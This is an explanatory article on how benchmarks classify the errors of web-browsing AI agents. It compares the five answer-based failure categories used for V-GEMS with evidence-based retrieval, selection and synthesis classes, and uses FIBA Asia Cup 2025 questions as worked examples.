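# How evaluations classify the errors of web-browsing AI agents: refusals, hallucination, incorrect answers, missing information and imprecision

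## How a browsing agent answers a question and how its answer is marked

A browsing agent is a language model that searches, opens and reads web pages over many steps before it answers a question. People use such agents when one search is not enough, for instance when a deadline is three menus deep in a conference website, or when the answer requires combining information from two pages. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and usually publish one number per agent, the share of questions it answered correctly.

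An agent can fail a question by giving up, stating something that appears on none of the pages it read, taking the wrong item from the right page, leaving out part of what the question asked for, or giving a month where the question asked for a day. *See and Remember* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses these five categories to label the failures of its own agent, V-GEMS. Other groups sort failures differently. To apply such a scheme, an evaluator has to know what the agent did at each stage of its work and the benchmark's expected answer.

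### One question from start to finish

One question from Wang and colleagues asks which team came second in the FIBA Asia Cup 2025. The agent receives the question and a root address, the page where it has to start, which in this case is the English home page of FIBA, the international basketball federation. The answer is on a history page elsewhere on the site, in a table of hosts and medal winners. The row for 2025 lists Saudi Arabia as host, followed by the medal winners AUS, CHN and IRI, so the correct answer is China.

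To reach the results table, an agent reads the home page and its links, opens the link that looks most likely to lead to past results, and repeats this on each new page. If the pages it opens don't lead to the table, it has to go back, and V-GEMS keeps a stack of visited addresses for that purpose. Once the table is open, the agent has to recognise that it has enough information, match the second-place column to the 2025 row, and write its answer. Researchers call the full record of a run a trajectory. It contains the agent's reasoning, its actions, what the pages returned and the final answer.

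Agents differ in what they take in from a page. Some read its text and a list of its links. Ai2's *Introducing MolmoWeb 2*, a December 2026 announcement, describes a family of agents that work visually, using the same pages and controls as people. V-GEMS uses both approaches. It scores each page on how well the text alone would serve. Legible text, relevance to the question and clear structure raise the score, while image galleries or captchas lower it. When the score falls below a threshold, V-GEMS passes the page to a model that can read images.

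They also differ in where they start. Wang and colleagues list starting at the root address as a limitation of their test, because a person on the open internet usually begins at a search engine, with no particular site in mind. *DR Tulu 2*, by Chen, Faria and colleagues, describes an agent that begins with a search. It sends a query to a search tool, reads the results, and repeats these steps until it arrives at an answer. One run often takes hundreds of searches.

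Runs of that length exceed the amount of text a model can process at once. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic-centred language model, describes one remedy that the model's developers used on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 hard questions. Whenever the accumulated text reaches 95,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the surrounding software deletes all earlier searches and their results, and the model continues without them. This matters for labelling errors afterwards, because a fact can appear in the trajectory but no longer be in the model's input when it writes its answer.

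### The explorer and the critic

*WebWalker* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) divides the loop between two agents with different instructions, a design that V-GEMS later adopted. The first agent, the explorer, only moves around the site and never answers the question. At step *t* it receives an observation *O*ₜ = (*p*ₜ, *l*ₜ), where *p*ₜ is the content of the current page and *l*ₜ is the set of links it can click. It writes down a thought and then takes an action *A*ₜ by choosing one of those links. It chooses according to a policy π(*A*ₜ | *H*ₜ), where *H*ₜ is the sequence of thoughts, actions and observations so far. It can take at most 15 actions.

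After each of the explorer's steps, the second agent, the critic, is told to extract anything useful for the question from the current page into a memory, and then to judge whether the memory holds enough to answer the question. If it does, the critic writes the answer and the run ends. Otherwise the explorer keeps clicking until the critic finds the material sufficient or the actions run out. On the basketball question, a critic that works well discards the home page, copies the 2025 row from the history page, and then writes the answer.

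With the memory, the critic doesn't have to process a long history full of menus and irrelevant text. But it can also lose information, because the prompt for the final answer includes the critic's notes and no longer the pages. If the critic copied only the winner from the table, the runner-up is lost unless the explorer opens the page again. The critic can also stop too early and give an incomplete answer, or never judge its information sufficient and give no answer.

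How much the division helps depends on the question. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the underlying model, WebWalker answered 37.5% of the benchmark's questions correctly, while ReAct, the standard single-agent loop of thought, action and observation, answered 33.8%. The gain was largest on easy questions that need two pages (47.5% against 32.5%), where the agent has to keep notes from the first page until it reaches the second. On the hardest two-page questions, the scores were nearly equal (15.8% against 15.0%). Wu and colleagues also varied the limit on actions between 5 and 25 and found that accuracy rose with it, so some of the failures at 15 actions came from the limit.

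### How researchers build the questions

The benchmark in these experiments, WebWalkerQA, has 680 questions in Chinese and English. To build it, Wu and colleagues collected the official websites of conferences, organisations, university departments and games, followed the links on each site, and had GPT-4o write questions from the pages they found. They then prompted a model to act as a strict judge and reject any question with a long or incorrect answer, or with unnatural wording. Human annotators rewrote and corrected the remaining questions.

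Half of the questions are single-source, meaning the answer is on one page somewhere below the root. The other half are multi-source and need two pages. The judge rejected a multi-source question if either page alone was enough to answer it. Wang and colleagues, who built their own 680 questions on the same plan, include an example of a multi-source question in their instructions, which asks who the advisor of the student mentioned in the news is. One page supplies the student's name and the other the advisor's.

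A question's difficulty depends on depth, the level at which a page lies in the site. Wang and colleagues count the root as level 1, so a page one click away is at level 2. For multi-source questions, they add the depths of the two pages. The table shows the difficulty levels and WebWalker's accuracy at each when it runs on GPT-4o.

| Level | Questions of each type | Single-source: depth | Accuracy | Multi-source: summed depth | Accuracy |
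|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 2 | 55.0% | 2–4 | 47.5% |
| Medium | 140 | 3 | 50.0% | 4–6 | 34.3% |
| Hard | 120 | 4 | 30.0% | 6–8 | 15.8% |

Accuracy falls as depth grows, as intended. But depth measures only how far a page is from the root, so the levels don't reflect how hard the page is to read. A dense table one click from the root may be harder to read correctly than a plain date three clicks down. The multi-source bands also overlap, so two questions with a summed depth of 4 can carry different labels.

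Benchmark creators who build questions from web pages know where each answer came from. A page known to contain the information that the answer rests on is a gold page ("golden page" in the WebWalker paper). In the basketball example, it is the history page. When an agent answers wrongly, the error probably came from its search if the trajectory shows that it never opened the gold page, and from its reading if it did.

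This inference can be wrong, since the same fact may appear on other pages too. For *HyperBrowseComp*, Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues (2026) had their question writers record the exact location of the evidence, down to the page number or the second in a video, and a path to it, but did not assume that this was the only valid path. BrowseComp-Plus, a variant with 830 of the BrowseComp questions, reduces the problem by replacing the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. According to *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), the BrowseComp-Plus annotators marked two sets of documents for each question: a strict set of gold documents, whose content is enough to derive the answer, and a broader set of evidence documents that are relevant to the topic. This lets evaluators measure the search separately from the answer. *Self-Evolving Search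 Index* (2026), for example, reports evidence recall, the share of the marked evidence documents that the agent retrieved at any point in its search.

The pages in a fixed collection also don't change. On the live web, an answer that was correct when someone wrote the question may be out of date by the time an agent looks for it. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by generating their questions on the day of the experiment, 25 November 2025.

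### Marking the answer

Each question in a benchmark has a reference answer, which is taken to be correct and is usually short, such as a name, a date or a number. Agents reply in sentences, so a program that checks for an exact match would reject "China finished second" when the reference answer is "China". Most evaluations therefore use an LLM judge, a language model instructed to mark answers.

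For WebWalker, Wu and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge. They instructed it to act as a teacher grading a quiz and gave it the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer. The judge reasons step by step, then writes CORRECT or INCORRECT. Its instructions tell it to ignore differences in phrasing and accept extra information that doesn't conflict with the reference. Wang and colleagues wrote stricter instructions, under which an answer that lacks a key part scores 0. The WebWalker instructions have no such rule, so the judge could pass an answer that would score 0 under Wang and colleagues' instructions.

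Neither judge sees any web page while marking. A mark of "correct" means that the answer agrees with the reference, so an agent can earn it by recalling the fact from training instead of finding it during the run. What a model recalls from training is called its parametric knowledge. To test how well models could answer WebWalkerQA questions from this knowledge alone, Wu and colleagues gave the questions to two models without web access. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 8.1% correctly and OpenAI's o1-preview 9.9%. In one example they give, o1 could not provide the date of a 2025 conference because its training data ended in October 2023.

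Aji and colleagues went further and removed such questions. They tested seven models without internet access on 500 candidate questions. For 121 of these, at least one model answered correctly. They dropped the 54 that two or more models had solved, and 23 that only one had solved but whose answers were so specific that a lucky guess was unlikely. The remaining 423 questions included 44 that one model had answered from memory or by luck.

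LLM judges seem fairly dependable at marking answers simply as right or wrong when the reference answer is short. Aji and colleagues had each model mark its own answers, which risks favouritism, but using other judges changed the accuracy figures by at most 0.8 percentage points. A judge has to do more when a task has no short reference answer. According to Ai2, during the training of MolmoWeb 2, a model judge read each browsing attempt as a whole and decided whether the agent had completed the task.

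The scores from 2025 understate what agents can do now. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) reports that a later agent scored 69.3% on the full WebWalkerQA, where WebWalker had reached 37.5%. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in late 2026, reports BrowseComp scores of 91.5% for that model and 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Newer tests can still be difficult. The best system on HyperBrowseComp, whose questions often depend on videos, scans or maps, answered 31.7% correctly.

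### What one accuracy figure hides

Suppose two agents each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly. The first opens the gold page for 50 questions, reads it correctly each time, and reports for the other 50 that it could not find the information. The second opens the gold page for all 100 but takes the wrong row from the table in half of them. Better navigation would help only the first agent, and more careful reading would help only the second. The difference also matters to users, because everything the first agent asserts is true, while half of what the second asserts is false and users can't tell which half.

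Accuracy figures can hide differences in which questions were answered correctly and how the others were missed. Aji and colleagues gave 30 of their questions to native speakers, who could browse but not use a language model. The people got 15 right and Gemini 3.7 Flash got 13, but they had only 8 correct answers in common. Of the 15 questions the people missed, they gave up on 4 and answered 11 wrongly.

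Some runs end without an answer. When Aji and colleagues ran Gemini 3.7 Flash inside OWL, a system that divides work among several agents, 93 of the 423 runs ended in a timeout, an exhausted budget or some other breakdown. They counted these runs as wrong, which gave a score of 17.7%, compared with 22.7% among completed runs. *Glasseek* (2026) reports a comparable effect for a small model on BrowseComp. The model scored 54.5% at its first attempt, with up to 500 turns per question. The developers then allowed up to four restarts, but only after an attempt that had used up its turns without an answer. The score rose to 61.6%, and the whole gain came from questions that the first attempt had left unanswered.

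The search tool also affects the score. When an outside search service replaced the provider's own, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on HyperBrowseComp rose from 19.2% to 26.7%, while Gemini 3.7 Flash's fell from 31.7% to 22.2%. A wrong answer may therefore result as much from what the search returned as from how the model used it. For 244 of the 423 questions, none of the five models that Aji and colleagues tested with built-in search gave a correct answer. These shared failures were especially common where the evidence was a graph or an image. The researchers point out that these patterns don't show whether a model failed to find the source, open it, interpret it or reason from it.

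## Five categories tied to three stages of the agent's work

Wu and colleagues sorted their agents' failed runs into three types. In some runs, the agent refused to answer or ended up in the wrong part of the site. In others, it exceeded the limit on actions. The rest were reasoning errors, in which the agent visited the gold page but still answered wrongly. One example is a question about the Inclusive Connections Lounge, which requires the agent to find the lounge's page and calculate a time from the information on it.

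This sorting separates agents that never reached the information from agents that had it and misused it, but it doesn't distinguish between kinds of misuse. If an agent has visited the gold page, copying the wrong row of a table, making up a name and answering half the question all count as reasoning errors. Wang and colleagues published a finer scheme with V-GEMS in March 2026. The scheme has one category for runs without an answer and four for failed answers, each tied to a stage of the agent's work.

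### The questions in EverWebQA

Wang and colleagues applied the scheme to failures on EverWebQA, a set of 680 questions they generated on the day of the experiment. They chose that number to match WebWalkerQA, so that size couldn't distort the comparison with WebWalker. They started from 1,000 official websites and, as in WebWalkerQA, had a language model write the questions from the pages. They told the model to write only questions with objective answers, such as the year a university was founded, and to exclude questions like "Is the game fun?"

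GPT-4o then checked each question against the pages it came from and rejected any whose answer could not be derived explicitly from them. It cleaned up the wording of the rest, for instance by replacing an unclear "its" with a name. This check matters for the error categories because, if every answer was on the site that day, an agent that reports finding nothing has failed. Wang and colleagues accept that a refusal can be valid when the information doesn't exist, but in their evaluation they treat every refusal as a run that stopped too early.

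Human annotators corrected the questions in WebWalkerQA, but the description of EverWebQA mentions only GPT-4o's check. GPT-4o also had no instruction to test whether a two-page question needs both pages. For example, Wang and colleagues present as multi-source a question that asks which team won the FIBA Asia Cup 2025 and who received the TISSOT MVP award (for the tournament's most valuable player), but FIBA (2025) gave both answers in a single press release.

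V-GEMS had an average success rate of 0.65 on EverWebQA, against 0.49 for WebWalker. That left roughly 240 of its 680 answers to explain.

### Reaching the information

An agent has to find information, interpret it, and then put together an answer, and each step needs the result of the one before. Wang and colleagues therefore treat a failure as a breakdown at one of these steps, and infer which one from the agent's answer.

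Refusal is the category for the navigation stage, in which the agent must reach the right page before it can interpret anything. It covers answers such as "I cannot find the information" as well as empty responses. The definition depends on Wang and colleagues' assumption that these refusals result from failed navigation, in which the agent follows a link to a dead end, doesn't know how to get back, and gives up.

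V-GEMS has a stack of visited addresses designed for this problem. When the agent follows a link, the stack stores the address it came from. If the new page is an error page or obviously irrelevant, the agent returns to the stored address and tries another link. It also checks the stack before each click to avoid opening the same page twice.

The scheme has no category for runs that exceed the limit on actions, which Wu and colleagues counted separately. Such a run normally ends without an answer, and the scheme counts an empty response as a refusal. An agent that stops after three clicks would therefore receive the same label as one that is still searching when its actions run out, although only the first gave up early.

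### Reading it faithfully

Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can report something false even after finding the right page. In a hallucination, the answer contains specific details, such as dates, numbers or names, that appear nowhere in the gathered web text. In an incorrect answer ("Totally Incorrect" in the paper), the agent misinterprets the text and gives a name or date that appears there but belongs to something else.

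They illustrate the difference with a question about the runner-up in the FIBA Asia Cup 2025, which was China. If the agent answers "Japan", they call it a hallucination, because Japan isn't in the 2025 row of the results table. If it answers "Australia", they call it an incorrect answer, because Australia is in that row but as the winner. Both answers score zero, but "Australia" suggests that the agent found the table and needed to read it more carefully, while "Japan" suggests that it wasn't using the table at all. The label depends on which pages the agent has gathered, since Japan is listed ninth in the final standings on the tournament page of FIBA (2025).

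Wang and colleagues also trace hallucination to a conflict between the model's parametric knowledge and the page, in which the model overrides what the page shows with plausible details of its own. They attribute incorrect answers to faulty reasoning about the right material. Agents commonly confuse parallel items, such as the deadline for a workshop and the deadline for the conference that hosts it. They also commonly ignore exclusions, for example by naming the champion when the question asks for the best-placed team other than the champion.

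The paper defines hallucination in two ways. The definition above comes from the instructions for the LLM judge. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues describe hallucinated information more broadly, as "objectively false or entirely absent" from the page content. By that definition, "Australia" would also be a hallucination, since it is false that Australia came second. The categories are distinct only under the narrower definition, which requires a hallucinated fact to be absent from the text.

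### Giving a complete and specific answer

The remaining two categories cover answers that contain nothing false but don't fully answer the question. Missing information ("Missing Key Info" in the paper) means the agent left out a required item or part. It might list three of five papers, or give an event's date but not its time when the question asked for both. In the paper's example, the agent answers the question about the winner and the MVP with only "Australia won the FIBA Asia Cup 2025."

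V-GEMS uses a counter outside the language model to address incomplete lists. If the question asks for five papers, the counter counts each paper that isn't a duplicate and lets the agent stop only when the total reaches five. If the question asks how many professors a department lists, the counter makes the agent continue to the last page of the list. It would probably not help with the question about the winner and the MVP, which doesn't specify a number of items or ask for a count. Wang and colleagues report that missing information persisted even in runs that had visited the correct pages.

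Imprecision means that an answer is broadly correct but less detailed than it should be. In the example, the agent is asked when the information on a web page about secondary-school places after the PSLE, Singapore's examination at the end of primary school, was last updated. The agent answers "Jul 2023", but the reference answer is 21 July 2023. According to Wang and colleagues, such an answer is often unusable in practice for anyone who needs an exact timeline. However, the question contains only the word "when" and does not specify that the answer must include a day, as the reference answer does.

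The categories also separate more useful answers from less useful ones. "Australia won" gives the person asking half of what they wanted, which is better than the false belief they would get from "Japan". For developers, the link between category and stage suggests where to look for a fix.

The five categories are also easy to apply. An evaluator needs only the question, the reference answer, the agent's answer and the text the agent gathered, so the categories work even when nobody has recorded where the evidence is. In contrast, identifying a reasoning error as Wu and colleagues define it requires knowing the gold page and checking whether the agent visited it.

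### How an answer gets its label

Wang and colleagues use an LLM judge twice, with a different prompt each time. They don't name the model that acts as the judge.

Under the marking prompt, the judge compares the agent's answer with the reference answer. It may accept small differences in wording if the meaning is identical, but the answer must contain the key names or facts of the reference. The judge writes out its reasoning and then gives a score of 1, or 0 if the answer is wrong, incomplete or absent.

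The labelling prompt is for failed answers. It adds the gathered web text, which the judge needs to tell an invented fact from a misread one. The judge must output only the name of one category, so the label, unlike the score, comes with no explanation to check.

The paper calls the gathered text "Web Information" but doesn't specify whether this means the full pages or the notes that the critic extracted from them, which can change an answer's label. For example, if the agent opens a page that mentions Japan but the critic leaves Japan out of its notes, a judge with only the notes would have grounds to call an answer that names Japan a hallucination, even though the name appears in the full page.

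The labelling prompt offers four categories (hallucination, incorrect answer, missing information and imprecision), but the paper's chart of errors includes a fifth, refusals. Wang and colleagues must have identified the refusals another way, which they don't explain. They could have used a simple program before the labelling step to find empty responses and phrases like "I cannot find", sorted the refusals by hand, or used another prompt.

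As an ordered list of decisions, the procedure looks like this:

1. If the answer contains every key part of the reference answer, it is correct and needs no label.
2. If the answer is empty, or the agent says that it can't find the information, the label is refusal.
3. If the answer states specific facts that appear nowhere in the gathered web text, the label is hallucination.
4. If the answer is wrong but uses material from the gathered web text, the label is incorrect answer.
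5. If everything in the answer is true but a required item or part is absent, the label is missing information.
6. If the answer is true but coarser than the question requires, the label is imprecision.

Step 1 comes from the marking prompt, and steps 3 to 6 follow the order of the categories in the labelling prompt. However, the judge has no instruction to check the categories in that order or to prefer one when several fit. Refusal comes before steps 3 to 6 here because those steps cannot test an answer that states no facts.

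The marking step affects all the error counts, because an answer that passes never gets an error label. The marking prompt explicitly rules out wrong answers, incomplete answers and failures to answer, but it doesn't mention vague ones. A strict judge will decide that "Jul 2023" lacks the key fact, so it counts as imprecise, while a more lenient judge will accept it as a success. The number of answers counted as imprecise can therefore change with the judge, even if the agent's answers stay the same.

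Invented details can also go unnoticed. Suppose the agent answers that Australia won and that the MVP was Jaylin Galloway, who scored 40 points in the final. FIBA gives his total as 23. The judge still has no reason to give a 0, because the answer contains both parts of the reference and the judge isn't shown any web pages while marking. The hallucination count therefore covers only inventions in failed answers, so an agent that adds false details to correct answers could have a low count.

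The labelling prompt has no option for "none of these" either. If the marking judge has wrongly rejected a good answer, or if the reference answer is mistaken, the judge must still name an error. Some bad answers also don't fit the categories well. For example, the agent might respond to the question about the runner-up by saying that Saudi Arabia hosted the tournament. That statement is true, specific and taken from the table, but it doesn't answer the question, and a judge could reasonably call it either incorrect or incomplete.

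### One question with five outcomes

The question about the winner and the MVP can produce all five errors. The reference answer is that Australia won and Jaylin Galloway was the MVP. Galloway is easy to confuse with Xavier Cooks, because Galloway was the MVP of the tournament and Cooks was the MVP of the final, according to *Australia edge China for FIBA Asia Cup 'three-peat'* (2025), a match report from the Philippine broadcaster GMA Network. FIBA's match report (2025) also names Cooks, as Australia's leading scorer with 30 points, so an agent that stays on the federation's site can come across both players.

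Suppose the agent has gathered that match report and the press release about the award. The table shows one possible answer for each category.

| Label | Agent's answer | Why the label fits |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I could not find this information." | The answer states no facts about the tournament. |
| Hallucination | "Australia won, and LeBron James was the MVP." | James's name appears nowhere in the gathered text. |
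| Incorrect answer | "Australia won, and Xavier Cooks was the MVP." | Cooks is in the text, but he didn't win this award. |
| Missing information | "Australia won." | The statement is true, but the MVP is absent. |
| Imprecision | "Australia won, and an Australian guard was the MVP." | The answer is true but doesn't identify the player. |

All five answers score 0, even though four of them name the right winner. The labels capture some of the differences between the answers, but not which half of the question the agent got right, which partial credit would be based on.

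Of the five examples, the one for imprecision is the most open to dispute. A judge could label it missing information instead, because the question asked for a name and the answer gives none. A description such as "an Australian guard" may fit several players, and the definitions don't specify how detailed a description must be to count as a vague name. Dates are easier to classify because they have a natural scale of detail. FIBA gives the tournament dates as 5–17 August 2025, and Australia won the final on the last day. If the second half of the question had asked for the date of the final, "August 2025" would have been a clear case of imprecision, because the month contains the right day, just as "Jul 2023" contains 21 July.

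### Answers with more than one fault

Each of the answers in the table has a single fault. Real answers can have several, and the judge must still choose one label.

For some combinations of errors, the definitions determine the category. Missing information and imprecision both require the agent's statements to be true, so a false statement rules them out. Suppose the agent answers, "Australia won the final by 12 points." The actual margin was one point, and the number 12 appears nowhere in the gathered text. The answer also leaves out the MVP. A judge that follows the definitions has to choose hallucination, so the omission is not recorded.

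This affects comparisons between versions of an agent. If a developer stops the agent from inventing scores, its answer to the same question may become "Australia won." The hallucination count then falls by one and the missing-information count rises by one. Someone who sees only the totals could conclude that the new version leaves out more, although the old version also left out the MVP.

Other combinations have no clear label. "China won, and LeBron James was the MVP" fits both incorrect answer and hallucination, because the text mentions China as the losing finalist and doesn't mention James at all. "A team in green and gold won" is too vague about the winner and omits the MVP. The prompt sets no priority among the categories, so the label depends on which fault the judge weighs more heavily, or perhaps on which category it reads first.

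How refusals are handled is undocumented, which matters when a refusal is only partial. An agent might answer, "Australia won, but I could not find who was the MVP." A program that searches for phrases like "could not find" would classify this as a refusal, and the statistics would omit the correct half of the answer. If the answer went to the labelling judge instead, the judge would probably label it missing information. That label is more accurate, but it would also apply to a bare "Australia won", which doesn't warn the user that anything is missing.

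An evaluator could avoid these problems by labelling each part of an answer separately. For a two-part question, each part can be correct, refused, invented, misread, omitted or too vague, which gives 6 × 6 = 36 combinations. One is fully correct, and Wang and colleagues' procedure groups the other 35 under five labels. Using five labels has practical advantages, because the judge makes one decision per answer and most categories contain enough of the roughly 240 failures to compare. Spread over 35 combinations, those failures would average about seven each.

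Labelling each part would still not show at which stage the agent failed. The answer "Australia won" can result from at least two different runs. In one, the agent opens the press release, which contains both facts, but writes down only one. This is the failure Wang and colleagues mean when they place missing information at the final stage. In the other, the agent opens only the results table, which lists the winner but not the MVP, and the critic judges too soon that the agent has enough information. The MVP never enters the gathered text, and the scheme assigns this failure to reach information to refusal.

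Conversely, an agent can open the right page and still refuse to answer if the critic's notes leave out the relevant line. The scheme would wrongly attribute this refusal to navigation. To tell such runs apart, an evaluator has to check the trajectory as well as the final answer and find where the agent lost the evidence.

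## Sorting failures by where the evidence was lost

An evaluator who has the trajectory and a list of gold pages can sort failures by the step at which the agent lost the evidence, regardless of how the answer reads. The trajectory shows which pages came up in the agent's searches and which of them it opened. An agent that answers "I could not find this information" and one that confidently gives a wrong name fall into the same class if they lost the evidence at the same step.

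### Retrieval, selection and synthesis

*Search, Inspect, Fetch* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures by where the agent lost the evidence. The agents search a fixed collection of pages. Each search returns up to five results, and the agent chooses which to open. A failed run is a retrieval failure if no gold page appeared in any search result, a selection failure if one appeared but the agent never opened it, and a synthesis failure if the agent opened one but still answered wrongly.

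To check these boundaries, the researchers traced five failed runs by hand. They present the runs as illustrations, not as a representative sample.

| Reference answer | Agent's answer | What the trajectory shows | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Santiago | No gold page appeared in any search result. | Retrieval failure |
| Laura Lojo-Rodriguez | Muhammad Faruque | No gold page appeared in any search result. | Retrieval failure |
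| Georgia Hirst | 1845 | No gold page appeared in any search result. | Retrieval failure |
| Taj-ul-Masajid | Faisal Mosque | Three of the four gold pages appeared, but the agent opened only a list of the largest mosques. | Selection failure |
| Red | White | The agent opened a section of a gold page that contained the answer. | Synthesis failure |

In the third run, the agent gave a number where the answer was a person's name, which suggests that it had also lost track of the question. The rule still counts this as a retrieval failure, because it classifies each run only by the first step that went wrong. An agent with many retrieval failures may also be a poor reader, but those runs don't measure how well it reads.

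In return, the labels are easy to reproduce. Once an answer has been marked wrong, a program can assign the label from the log, whereas the five-category scheme needs an LLM judge to compare the answer with the gathered text. The rule also covers refusals without a separate category. For example, if an agent opens the right page and then says it found nothing, that is a synthesis failure.

Wang, Chen and colleagues compared an agent that opens whole pages with their own agent, Sieve, which sees the section headings and a short extract for each search result and opens individual sections. On a version of BrowseComp-Plus, retrieval failures occurred on 42.7–46.5% of all questions and accounted for about two-thirds of the failures. By contrast, on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, synthesis failures occurred on 48.2–60.1% of all questions.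 Sieve had fewer selection failures than the whole-page agent on every collection, but the share of synthesis failures differed little between the two agents.

The same agent can therefore seem limited by its search on one benchmark and by its reading on another. Some of the synthesis failures may be correct answers in different words, because the researchers used exact matching for this analysis. On the BrowseComp-Plus questions, 34.5% of Sieve's answers counted as correct under exact matching and 37.2% under an LLM judge.

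### Accuracy as a product of three probabilities

The three classes correspond to three steps that must all succeed. Let *R* mean that a gold page appears in the search results, *O* that the agent opens it, and *C* that the answer is correct. If the agent can answer correctly only after opening a gold page, then

P(*C*) = P(*R*) × P(*O* | *R*) × P(*C* | *R*, *O*)

The first factor is how often the search returns a gold page. The second is how often the agent opens the page when the search returns it, and the third is how often the agent answers correctly after opening it.

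In an invented example, an agent has success rates of 0.60 for retrieval, 0.80 for selection and 0.75 for synthesis. Out of 100 questions, a gold page appears for 60, the agent opens it for 48, and it answers 36 correctly. The other 64 questions consist of 40 retrieval failures, 12 selection failures and 12 synthesis failures. The agent is worse at synthesis, where it fails on 12 of 48 questions (25%), than at selection, where it fails on 12 of 60 (20%). The two counts are equal because fewer questions reach synthesis.

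The counts also overstate how much better search would help. With perfect retrieval and the other two rates unchanged, the invented agent would answer 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% of the questions correctly. The gain is 24 percentage points rather than 40 because the agent would still fail 16 of the 40 recovered questions at a later step. The gain may be even smaller, since questions whose gold pages are hard to find may also be harder to answer.

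The published figures are enough for part of the calculation. In Sieve's runs on BrowseComp-Plus, a gold page appeared for 56.6% of the questions and exact-match accuracy was 34.5%, so the product of the second and third factors is about 0.345 / 0.566 = 0.61. On MuSiQue, a gold page appeared for 95.4% of the questions but accuracy was 29.2%, so the product is about 0.31.

These estimates assume that no agent answers correctly without a gold page, which is nearly true here. In Sieve's runs, no gold page appeared in the results for 43.4% of the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions, while the lowest reported share of retrieval failures is 42.7%. If that figure is Sieve's, the agent answered about six questions correctly without a gold page. It could have found the answer on another page, drawn on its parametric knowledge or guessed correctly.

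### A confident answer from the wrong page

The main argument for sorting by evidence is that it identifies the mistake when an agent reads the wrong page correctly. Suppose an agent looking for the runner-up in the FIBA Asia Cup 2025 opens the results of an earlier tournament and copies the second-placed team. Under the five-category scheme, this is an incorrect answer because the name is in the gathered text. The V-GEMS paper attributes incorrect answers to misreading the right material, but this agent accurately copied a table from the wrong page. A developer who relied on the label would try to improve the agent's reading. Under the three-way rule, the run is a retrieval failure if the 2025 results never came up, and a selection failure if they came up and the agent ignored them.

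A careful reader would have noticed the wrong year, which is one argument for the five-category label, but the agent would still have had to find the 2025 page to get the answer.

The Faisal Mosque run may be a real case of this kind. If the list of the largest mosques includes the Faisal Mosque, a judge using the five categories could justifiably call the answer incorrect, even though the agent never opened a page with the evidence.

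Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) describe a similar pattern, which they call candidate capture, in *K-BROWSECOMP*, a benchmark of questions about Korean topics. One question required the agent to identify a television drama and then find a song from its soundtrack. The agent started from the clues about the song, settled on the wrong drama, *My Lawyer, Mr. Jo*, and answered "Trapped Heart", a song from that drama's soundtrack. In such runs, the agent's later searches stay close to the candidate it has already chosen, so the pages it finds seem to support the answer.

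WebWalker's error types handle these cases better because Wu and colleagues grouped agents that ended up in the wrong place with those that refused to answer. They don't explain the grouping, but it makes sense if errors are classified by whether the agent reached the evidence.

However, this classification groups an honest "not found" with a false statement, and it assumes that an agent that refuses has not found the evidence. Wu and colleagues observed that smaller models in a ReAct loop tended to stop after a few steps whether or not they had found relevant information. An evaluator could check the log to see which of those agents had already opened the gold page.

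### How often agents reach the evidence and still fail

Published error analyses differ widely on whether agents mostly fail before or after they reach the right page. Much of this variation comes from the agents and tasks tested.

*WebNavigator* (2026) describes an agent that works from a map of each website. Before any task, a program clicks through the site and stores a screenshot of each page it finds. During a task, the agent describes the page it needs, a retriever finds 30 candidates, and a model selects one. Software then takes the agent there by the shortest route. The researchers tested the agent on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on five kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a map service. Some tasks ask for information, while others require an action such as editing a product's price.

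With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent completed 63.3% of the tasks, and the researchers inspected every failed trajectory by hand. They attributed 12.4% of the failures to retrieval, because the model selecting pages chose the wrong one or none. They classified 58.7% as execution failures, in which the agent reached the right page but gave a wrong answer, missed a condition, used the wrong output format or misjudged whether it had finished. In another 9.1%, the agent ran out of steps. The remaining 19.8% were due to mistakes in the benchmark's annotations or unexpected website behaviour.

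The low share of retrieval failures reflects the map as much as the model. A suitable page was among the 30 candidates for 95.7% of the agent's queries but ranked first for only 63.8%. When the researchers removed the selecting model and sent the agent to the top-ranked page, success on tasks that span several websites fell from 72.9% to 54.2%. Selecting the right page can therefore matter a great deal even when retrieval almost always succeeds.

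In *GTA*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite with agents that had no map. Their tasks, such as comparing the career strikeouts of two baseball players, require information from at least two pages. They recorded a shortest path through the site to the answer for each task, then examined a random sample of 100 failed tasks. In 90% of them, the agent had not reached all the required pages. Sometimes it followed links that looked relevant but weren't, or got stuck in a loop. In 40% of the failures the agent stopped too early, and in 40% it relied too heavily on the site's search box. These categories overlap, and stopping early can cause an agent to miss a page.

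Several differences in setup contribute to the gap between the two results. The GTA agents ran on GPT-4o, an older model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a GTA task counts as a navigation failure if even one of the required pages is missing. Annotators who checked 100 generated tasks also confirmed 87% of the reference answers, so a few of the agents' failures may be errors in the benchmark.

The largest count comes from PDF collections, not the web. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) introduces MADQA, a set of 2,250 questions about 800 documents, for which annotators marked the smallest set of pages needed to answer each question. The agents search the text and then look at images of the pages. Among 3,273 errors by agents running on different models, the shares were as follows:

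| Type of error | What happened | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Wrong document | 35.7% |
| Navigation | Right document, wrong page | 23.0% |
| Comprehension | Right page, wrong answer | 28.8% |
| Refusal | No answer | 12.6% |

In at least 58.7% of the errors, then, the agent did not get to the right page. But the totals combine models that fail in very different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the wrong document for 4.0% of all questions and misread the right page for 8.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the wrong document for 21.4%. GPT-4.1 Nano, the weakest model, refused to answer 48.2% of the 500 test questions. That is about 241 refusals, more than half of the roughly 412 across all models. A pooled figure can therefore reflect one weak model more than how agents usually behave.

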